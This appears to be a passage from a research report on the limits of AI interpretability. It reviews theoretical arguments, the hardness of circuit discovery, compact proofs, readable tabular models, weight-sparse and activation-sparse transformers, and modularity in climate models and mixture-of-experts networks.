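Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The theorems support this for models that have no short, accurate description, but they don't prove that useful models lack one.

### More distinctions than descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies a counting argument to a model's internal states. It defines a property as any set of these states, such as all the states in which the model is representing Paris. If neuron activities are real numbers, there are infinitely many states, and Cantor's theorem shows that the sets of states form a larger infinity than the states. Finite descriptions, whether in words, equations or code, form the smallest kind of infinity, so some properties have no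 finite description.

Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so Pierucci and colleagues also give a finite version. A system with N states has 2^N properties. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states and 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Listing a property's states would describe it, but for a large network the list would be too long to write out.

As with random functions, almost all of these properties are irrelevant. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most are arbitrary ways of dividing the space of states, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses. A property that a model uses must also have a finite description, namely the part of the network that computes it. The model could still lack a description in concepts that people have. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in this possibility, which they call a xeno-representation.

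Pierucci and colleagues' better argument is about how researchers search. Many methods start from a human concept such as refusal or truthfulness and look for a matching pattern in the network, so they mostly find familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues propose first looking for patterns that recur and that change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, then asking whether those patterns have a name. They leave open whether trained models contain any such patterns without a name.

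### Is the valuable part the unexplainable part?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for something much stronger than Rao's theorem. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model, meaning that a set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on all inputs.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that followed if-then rules collected from interviews with specialists.
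3. Expert systems are much weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore can't cover everything that the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

The second step fails. Historical expert systems contained the rules that engineers could get from specialists and write down. Their weakness is evidence about those rules, but not about every possible set of rules, including much longer sets or ones that researchers might discover by studying a trained network. The program that runs a language model is itself a finite set of exact rules, and it is as capable as the model. It contains too many numbers for anyone to read, but its length doesn't create a contradiction.

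The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the second step held. If no readable rules cover everything a model does, the remainder could consist of errors and noise. To show that it contains the valuable part, one would have to remove it and test what the model can no longer do.

Cheng also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that models could not explain themselves. That theorem is about true statements that a formal system cannot prove. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and some programs do print their own source code.

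The historical evidence for the argument is more convincing. Cheng quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we know more than we can tell", and decades of work on expert systems support him. Specialists could not put most of their skill into rules, but neural networks learned much of it from examples. This is good evidence that a short list of if-then rules will not reproduce a language model, though good explanations of other kinds may exist.

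### The cost of finding a circuit

A short explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out particular tasks. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks of neurons that also form part of most language models.

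One problem is to find a circuit, meaning a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete: a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through all the inputs.

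Adolfi and colleagues found it similarly hard to identify which neurons would change the output if removed, or which neurons every working circuit must include. Both problems remain hard even in networks with few layers, and several standard kinds of approximation also fail.

An easier problem is to find a working circuit and one neuron it needs. The network works with all its neurons and fails with none, so if they are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break it. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think popular search methods find circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

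*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a search can return a larger circuit than necessary. A toy network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The network combines all six with ⊕, and since equal terms cancel, the output is x₂. The first component alone is enough. But a search that removes one component at a time can get stuck on the first three, because removing any one of them gives wrong answers, even though removing the second and third together leaves the output correct. The second and fourth components also form a working circuit, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone. An explanation based on that pair would be correct but needlessly complicated, since the network only copies one bit.

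These hardness results are about the worst case. If computer scientists are right that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, no method is fast on every network, but one could still be fast on nearly all the networks that people train. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true, for example, is NP-complete, yet modern solvers handle many large practical formulas. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the single-input version of their problem translates efficiently into this logic problem, so the same solvers may help. They acknowledge that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they read the mixed results of existing methods as evidence against it. Researchers have to measure how large circuits are in practice.

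This kind of hardness comes from the number of possible combinations of components, not from complex behaviour. A network can have many such combinations and still compute something as simple as x₂.

Hadad and colleagues show that exact guarantees are possible for small image-recognition networks. They join a network and a proposed circuit at their inputs, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. By contrast, circuits found by the usual sampling methods could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input.

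### Proofs that use an explanation

Explaining a network should also make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time.

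The networks had a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the inputs. Gross and colleagues found that it gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copied the number with the most weight. They wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy, which used this explanation to different degrees. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. They also counted the "unexplained dimensions", the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were right.

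| Type of proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's separate paths individually | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Approximate the attention weights more cheaply | 2^21 | 2^12 | 31.6% |

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The second proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of wrong numbers can cause no more error than the worst of them would alone. So if the network is right on all the simple sequences relevant to a complicated one, it must also be right on the complicated one. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five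 percentage points.

Shorter proofs needed more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. For proofs of equal length, a more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee. One refinement relied on knowing that certain quantities barely vary. Without this refinement, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues could not find a short proof for the copying step. They knew that the head copied numbers but did not fully understand how its weights did so, so they had to multiply out the matrices. Small errors that add up also caused trouble. If 100 errors of size 1 are equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is usually around 10, but a proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it includes a reason why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case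 error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

Some of what the explanation left out was useless. The attention weights also depended slightly on each number's position, and removing that dependence changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is a small counterexample to Cheng's claim that the unexplained part is the valuable part. But finding the largest of four numbers is a simple task, so the experiment measures the cost of using an explanation without testing whether complexity makes explanations harder to find.

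Later researchers have extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes proofs for networks that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and other group operations, and reports that more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. The method is hard to extend to larger models mainly because people have to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores avoiding this with crosscoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs to pretrained transformers by limiting its guarantees about an internal mechanism to inputs close to one that researchers have already examined.

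Another way to deal with accumulating errors is to give up certainty and estimate what usually happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for untrained multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. Its method estimates the average loss from the weights, without running the network on any examples, and is substantially more efficient than averaging over random inputs. Random weights have no description much shorter than themselves, so the result shows that a network can have predictable average behaviour even when it is almost impossible to compress. The method may not work as well on trained networks, because training creates dependencies between weights that random ones lack.

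### Opacity in the learning process

Stein and Raidl attribute the opacity of training to its complexity. They call this "learning opacity" and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a finished network relies on. They argue that even with full access to the training process, researchers often lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to steer the result and to foresee its general character without doing the full calculation. This resembles computational irreducibility, but they don't claim that no shortcut exists.

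In one example, a network learned a task when its random starting weights were drawn from one distribution but failed when they were drawn from another that differed in a single parameter. In another, a change to one training image too slight for a person to see reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data matters too. When networks were trained on simple shapes before more varied ones, their accuracy on new shapes depended on when the switch took place.

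Feedback between the weights adds a less direct difficulty by making the equations of training hard to analyse, so researchers rely on experiments and statistics instead. Stein and Raidl list common faults in those experiments, such as designs that favour the result the researchers want, vague concepts and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Better research practice could correct much of this, so these faults are weak evidence that the opacity cannot be removed.

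The other two examples are also less discouraging than they look, because in both, researchers used mathematics to find something they could not have found by inspection. The starting weights that worked came from calculating how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer. The researchers who altered the training image found the right change by calculating how each training image affects the network's predictions.

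Stein and Raidl nevertheless suspect that attempts to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream", except for building learning algorithms that are interpretable from the start. Networks trained this way might perform worse, but the argument cannot establish how much worse. That would require training them and measuring what they can do.

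## Experiments that train models to be readable

Researchers have made such measurements longest on tables of data, where each row might be a patient or a loan applicant and each column holds a named fact such as age or income. They also first charted the trade-off using this kind of data.

### Prediction from tables

In 2016 David Gunning, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, presented a chart of accuracy against explainability. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the chart placed deep neural networks at one end, as the most accurate and least understandable method. It placed decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, at the other end.

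Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds readable models for hospitals and courts, objected that there was no data behind the chart. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she pointed out that the chart's axes had no units and that it was unclear which algorithms anyone would run to produce it. In slides for a later talk, she called it "phony baloney". She claims that when a dataset's columns have clear meanings, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than short lists of rules.

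One argument for readable models is that a comparison on a fixed dataset misses their main benefit. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how people had collected them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

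Nautilus describes a team in Pittsburgh that wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Its neural networks were more accurate than any other method, but a less accurate, readable model contained a rule that sent home pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The hospital had always put such patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked like a sign of low risk. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. They were more accurate on the hospital's records, but those records reflected the intensive-care policy, and following the rule would have ended that policy.

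Rudin's best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about the person, and its developer keeps the formula secret. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced three rules based on age and past crimes that predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS did. The short list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin (2021) gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

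This tie is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. COMPAS is opaque at least partly because its owner keeps the formula secret, and publishing it would remove that part of its opacity. Arrests may also be hard to predict from such facts by any method, in which case a complex model would have no advantage.

Opaque models have improved since Rudin's paper. TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on large collections of artificial tables, can fill in missing answers in a new table without further training. On the September leaderboard in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the best version has an Elo rating of 2250. CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, has 1479 even after tuning. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a 771-point gap means the stronger player should win about 99 games in 100.

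Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much, and the margins here are modest. *TabTune* (2025) reports that models like TabPFN usually beat collections of trees by two to four percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a method similar to CatBoost, on 49 datasets. The advantage also appears in lending, where Rudin had seen no need for opaque models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a version of TabPFN beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

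These figures compare opaque methods with each other, since CatBoost and XGBoost models are also too large to read. The Explainable Boosting Machine is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each column, and a person can plot and check every curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds it competitive with XGBoost on several widely used datasets. Together, these results suggest that readable models now trail the best opaque ones by a few percentage points, though the comparisons used different datasets. The opaque models may not stay opaque, since *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found interpretable structure inside TabPFN.

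This mildly supports the weak claim that an unreadable model would do better. It has little bearing on emergent complexity because each of these models only fills in one column of a table.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Text doesn't come with named columns, so a language model has to form its own internal variables. An ordinary model seems to store more variables than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by removing nearly all of the model's connections.

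The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

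The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared list of numbers called residual channels. In an ordinary model, every neuron can read from and write to all of these channels. In a model trained to have few nonzero weights, each neuron can use only a few, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many channels.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

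For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, which are individual neurons or channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an adjustable number that determines whether the node stays in the circuit, then adjusts these numbers to reduce a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes. It freezes each node outside the circuit at its average activity over the training text, so the node can't carry any information about the particular input.

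The target loss for the search is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of edges in these circuits. They reason that a person explaining a behaviour must understand every connection involved, so a circuit with ten edges takes less work than one with a thousand. They acknowledge that edge count is only a proxy. As another measure, they tested how well circuits worked when each node could take only two values, which would make the node simpler to describe. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger.

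### The measured frontier

At the same loss on the training text, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model, which uses nearly all its weights. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. The difference in circuit size may depend partly on the search method, because Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary models are sparser than many researchers had assumed.

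Gao and colleagues then varied the number of nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. This supports the weak claim that making a model of a given size more readable reduces its capability.

The trade-off between capability and readability changes with the size of the model, however. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. A wider network has more places to put its connections, and each doubling of the total number of weights adds roughly one bit of choice for every nonzero weight. It also has fewer connections per neuron.

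Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Training also can't skip the weights that are zero, because the algorithm computes an update for every weight before deciding which ones to keep.

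The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Leo Gao, the lead author, wrote in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train special models is a downside, but one the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

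### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest circuit closes strings with the matching quotation mark. The model should follow `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

An attention head computes a key and a value for each token so far (a token is a word or fragment of text that the model handles as a unit). It compares the keys with a query computed from the current token, then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

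1. The model reads the opening bracket and quotation mark as a single token. An early layer computes two numbers from it. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and near zero for other tokens, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Its query is always positive, so it puts most of its weight on the opening quotation mark and copies the type from there.
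3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double quotation mark. If it is negative, it predicts a single one.

A programmer might well have written the same procedure. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The others may serve different purposes, and only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text. A component can be essential to one behaviour without being dedicated to it, as with the transistors that Jonas and Kording studied.

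### A circuit that counts brackets

In Python, a list can contain other lists, as in `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`. At the end of a row, the model must output either one closing bracket or two. A simplified diagram of the circuit that does this has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the detector's average over the whole text. The model uses this average as its estimate of how deeply nested the list is.
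3. A second attention head turns the estimate into a yes-or-no answer. It becomes active only when the average is above a threshold, and the model then predicts two closing brackets.

This is an odd way to count, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.075. In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to misclassify it as flat.

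Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. On long nested lists, the full model often closed one bracket instead of two, and the errors correlated with the strength of the channel that carried the average. Dense models of similar capability made the same error, which suggests that they use a similar method.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a second error, in which an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average and make the model close two brackets. The model made this error when they tested it.

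This is one of the best results in the study because the researchers used their explanation of the mechanism to predict correctly what the model would do on inputs they hadn't used to find that mechanism. Someone who tested the model only on lists of ordinary length would have concluded that it could count brackets.

The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of the three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. The channels in the finished description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without already knowing what task to look for.

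### Whether the small circuit is the one the model uses

A search that rewards small circuits could find one that does the task differently from how the model normally does it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this by repeating much of the earlier work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, the difference in size was smaller and appeared in only some models.

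Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue a phrase about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when", instead of "he" and "she". No model would have learned to do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but the search had still assembled a mechanism for a behaviour the model didn't have.

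Another test used phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". If the two people are always a man and a woman, the model can get this right by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The two methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. In those cases, the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first method. Drori ran the search 100 times on mixed pairs, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only the second method and were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs.

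These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the examples used to find them, but they would have misrepresented how the model works. Drori blames the search and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Drori also switched off the unused nodes completely instead of freezing them at their averages, which made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. With the unused nodes frozen, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes.

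The bracket circuit is better supported because its predictions held in the full model. Without that kind of test, a circuit's number of edges indicates how easy the explanation is to read, but not whether it is true.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models would be more useful if they helped researchers understand the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this with "bridges", which translate between the internal activity of a dense model and that of a sparse one.

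In one experiment, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model that was already trained, with a bridge before each attention or neuron layer. Each bridge learns to convert the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. The training also runs hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest, and penalises any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the original dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to do similar things to the dense model at similar stages.

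To test the result, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the channel that recorded the type of quotation mark and edited it to indicate a single mark. They then used the bridge to make the equivalent change in the dense model, and its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon.

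This shows that a readable variable in one model can control behaviour in another, at least in four-layer networks, but not that the rest of the dense model's computation matches the sparse model's. The researchers suggest that people could train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, instead of explaining a whole frontier model.

### Reading one weight at a time

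Each circuit explains one task. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a single weight has a meaning that holds across all of a model's inputs.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at what the places had in common. For one weight, the best guess was that the current word is "import" or "from".

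To score a guess, they removed the weight and restored it only where the program predicted it mattered. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it in the predicted places leaves the loss 0.0001 above its original value, the guess has recovered 90% of the effect. They also tried the reverse, restoring the weight everywhere except in the predicted places, which should recover very little. A weight counted as interpretable if the guess recovered at least 75% of the effect and the reverse recovered at most 25%. They excluded guesses that applied to more than half of the text, because a program that predicts the weight matters everywhere would recover the full effect.

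The strictest version of the test repeated the scoring on ten fresh samples of text:

| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the guess | Reliably interpretable on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, a fair number of weights seemed readable on the original text, but most of their descriptions fit that sample by chance and failed on fresh text. Many more descriptions held up in the sparse models. These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation.

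Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have meanings that the short programs couldn't express, since the programs mostly looked at one or two neighbouring words and couldn't easily track, for example, whether a string was still open. Using a different language model to write the guesses changed the exact percentages but not the order of the four models.

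For the weights that passed, the descriptions cover when each weight matters but not what it does. One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers, and its nine incoming weights responded to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. This describes the neuron more precisely, but explaining how the model uses numbers would still require tracing the neuron's outgoing connections.

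### Attempts to go further in 2026

A year after OpenAI's paper, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, still lists training stability and scale as the main limitations of weight-sparse models.

An alternative to constraining a model's weights is to limit how many of its neurons are active at a time. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can pass on a signal for any given token.

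The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so the extra neurons alone don't account for the difference.

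Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. For the phrase "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the model's confidence that the next word was "eat". One of them responds to hunger. When the researchers reversed its signal, the model became much less likely to predict "eat" and more likely to predict unrelated verbs such as "spin". Of the 15 other phrases they tried, 14 needed fewer than 50 neurons.

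The most encouraging result concerns the cost. They trained 35 models with different widths and different limits on active neurons, and found that the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the neuron layers relative to the smallest model and K is the number of neurons that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. If this held for large models, readable neurons would be affordable.

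These results call for caution because the formula comes from very small models trained on simple stories, and up to 23% of the neurons in the widest models never became active. The dense model that matched the chosen sparse model's loss also had only an eighth as many neurons. The sparse model's neurons are easier to label, but each still connects to every channel, so the wiring between them is as dense as before.

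A 2022 experiment shows that restricting one part of a network can shift the interpretability problem to another part. According to Barez and colleagues, the experiment made neurons compete so that the strongest suppressed the others, and more neurons came to represent a single concept each. But the suppressed neurons still carried weak mixtures of concepts, which a later step in the network amplified. Limiting the weights themselves makes it harder for mixed concepts to get through this way, but has much greater drawbacks.

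### From closing brackets to complex behaviour

OpenAI's tasks have short solutions. A programmer could close a string in a few lines of code, so it isn't surprising that a network can do it with a few connections. The study shows that sparse training can bring out a short mechanism where one exists, but it doesn't show whether complex behaviour has one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked below Leo Gao's announcement of the paper (2025) how the method could scale. He wrote that a model's high-level goals presumably involve many more parts than the handful in the string circuit.

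Gao and colleagues also expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, even if everything goes well, and people may need AI to help understand them. If things go badly, some behaviour may have no simple description.

The measured frontier relates capability, in the form of prediction loss, to circuit size on simple tasks. A model that predicts code better probably also behaves in more complex ways, but nobody measured that, so the frontier doesn't settle the question either. To test the claimed trade-off, researchers would have to measure how quickly circuits grow as tasks become more complex. If doubling the number of interacting rules roughly doubled the number of edges, people could still hope to understand complex behaviour piece by piece. The strong claim would look more plausible if circuits grew much faster than task complexity.

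The bracket circuit is a small example of behaviour that comes from interaction. A bracket in a comment has nothing to do with the list below it, but the model's counter included it because it averaged over all the text, regardless of what each part was for. The model's designers hadn't planned for this combination of comment and list, but the researchers predicted the resulting error from four connections. Large models contain far more mechanisms that could interfere with each other in this way, and even a readable description of each separate circuit won't show which combinations matter.

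## Experiments with systems built from modules

Dividing a system into modules leaves fewer interactions to check, because parts interact strongly within a module but only weakly, through a known interface, with everything else. A hundred parts that all interact form 4,950 pairs. If the same parts are grouped into ten modules of ten, each module has 45 internal pairs, or 450 in all, and the modules themselves form another 45 pairs. The total is then 495 interactions, a tenth as many.

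The saving depends on treating each pair of modules as a single interaction. Two modules of ten parts each have 100 pairs of parts between them, so the 45 pairs of modules contain 4,500 pairs of parts. If all of these matter, the total is 4,950 again.

### Simon's argument for hierarchy

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the links between its modules are weak but not negligible. One example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest. In this report's terms, the room temperatures are a coarse-graining, which works because the walls between rooms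 are thick.

Simon also argued, with a parable about two watchmakers, that complex systems that last tend to have this structure. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts its maker. One builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts and loses little work, while the other has to start the whole watch again. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. By this argument, the complex systems that have had time to evolve are mainly those with stable intermediate stages.

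Simon thought hierarchical structure was a major reason people can understand complex systems at all. But he also saw that hierarchies might seem common because people fail to notice or understand complex systems of other kinds.

The parable gives little reason to expect modules in a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished pieces, and the network can still work if its functions overlap. Engineers who want modules probably have to build them in, and then check that they survive training.

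### How tuning blurs modules

Climate models have separate components for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and smaller sub-models for processes such as cloud formation. Even so, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to work out which parts are responsible for a model's successes and failures.

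One reason is tuning, which Lenhard (2016) describes in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*. Clouds involve processes far too small for a global model to simulate, so scientists represent them with adjustable numbers, such as one that controls how much moisture the air takes up. They choose values that make the whole model match observations. If the ocean component runs slightly too warm, a setting that makes clouds reflect too much sunlight could cancel the error, and correcting the ocean would then make the model worse. The two components are still separate pieces of code, but neither can be understood without the other. Programmers' quick fixes, which work in the current model for reasons nobody fully understands, have a similar effect.

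O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, considers it too strong to claim that errors cannot be traced to components, because climate scientists do trace them. When a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran too hot on new emissions data, scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the cloud components as the main cause. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the clouds were at fault only in combination with everything else, but O'Loughlin points out that this reply would work against any diagnosis, and so it would make the evidence irrelevant. The example suggests that diagnosis is laborious but still possible when the boundaries between modules are blurred.

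Training a neural network is a form of tuning on a much larger scale, so errors in one module can easily come to offset errors in another. A diagram of the network's modules may therefore be a poor guide to what each one does.

### Experts that engineers built for efficiency

Many of the largest language models contain visible modules. Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several alternatives, called experts. A small router scores each expert based on the token's internal state. The model runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

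Engineers adopted the mixture-of-experts design to save computation. Mixtral, a model the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token. It therefore uses only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion parameters at a time.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model need not specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry, despite their name. Developers usually add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts, because an overloaded expert would hold up the others. This penalty works against specialisation by subject. If half the training text were computer code, a single expert in code would get far more than its share of tokens.

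Mistral's researchers found no obvious division by topic among the experts in Mixtral. The router sent biology and philosophy papers to much the same experts. Its choices depended more on surface features. For example, it sent the indentation in code to the same few experts. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI later found clearer specialisation by subject and vocabulary in OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Experts may therefore be easier to describe when there are more of them and each does less.

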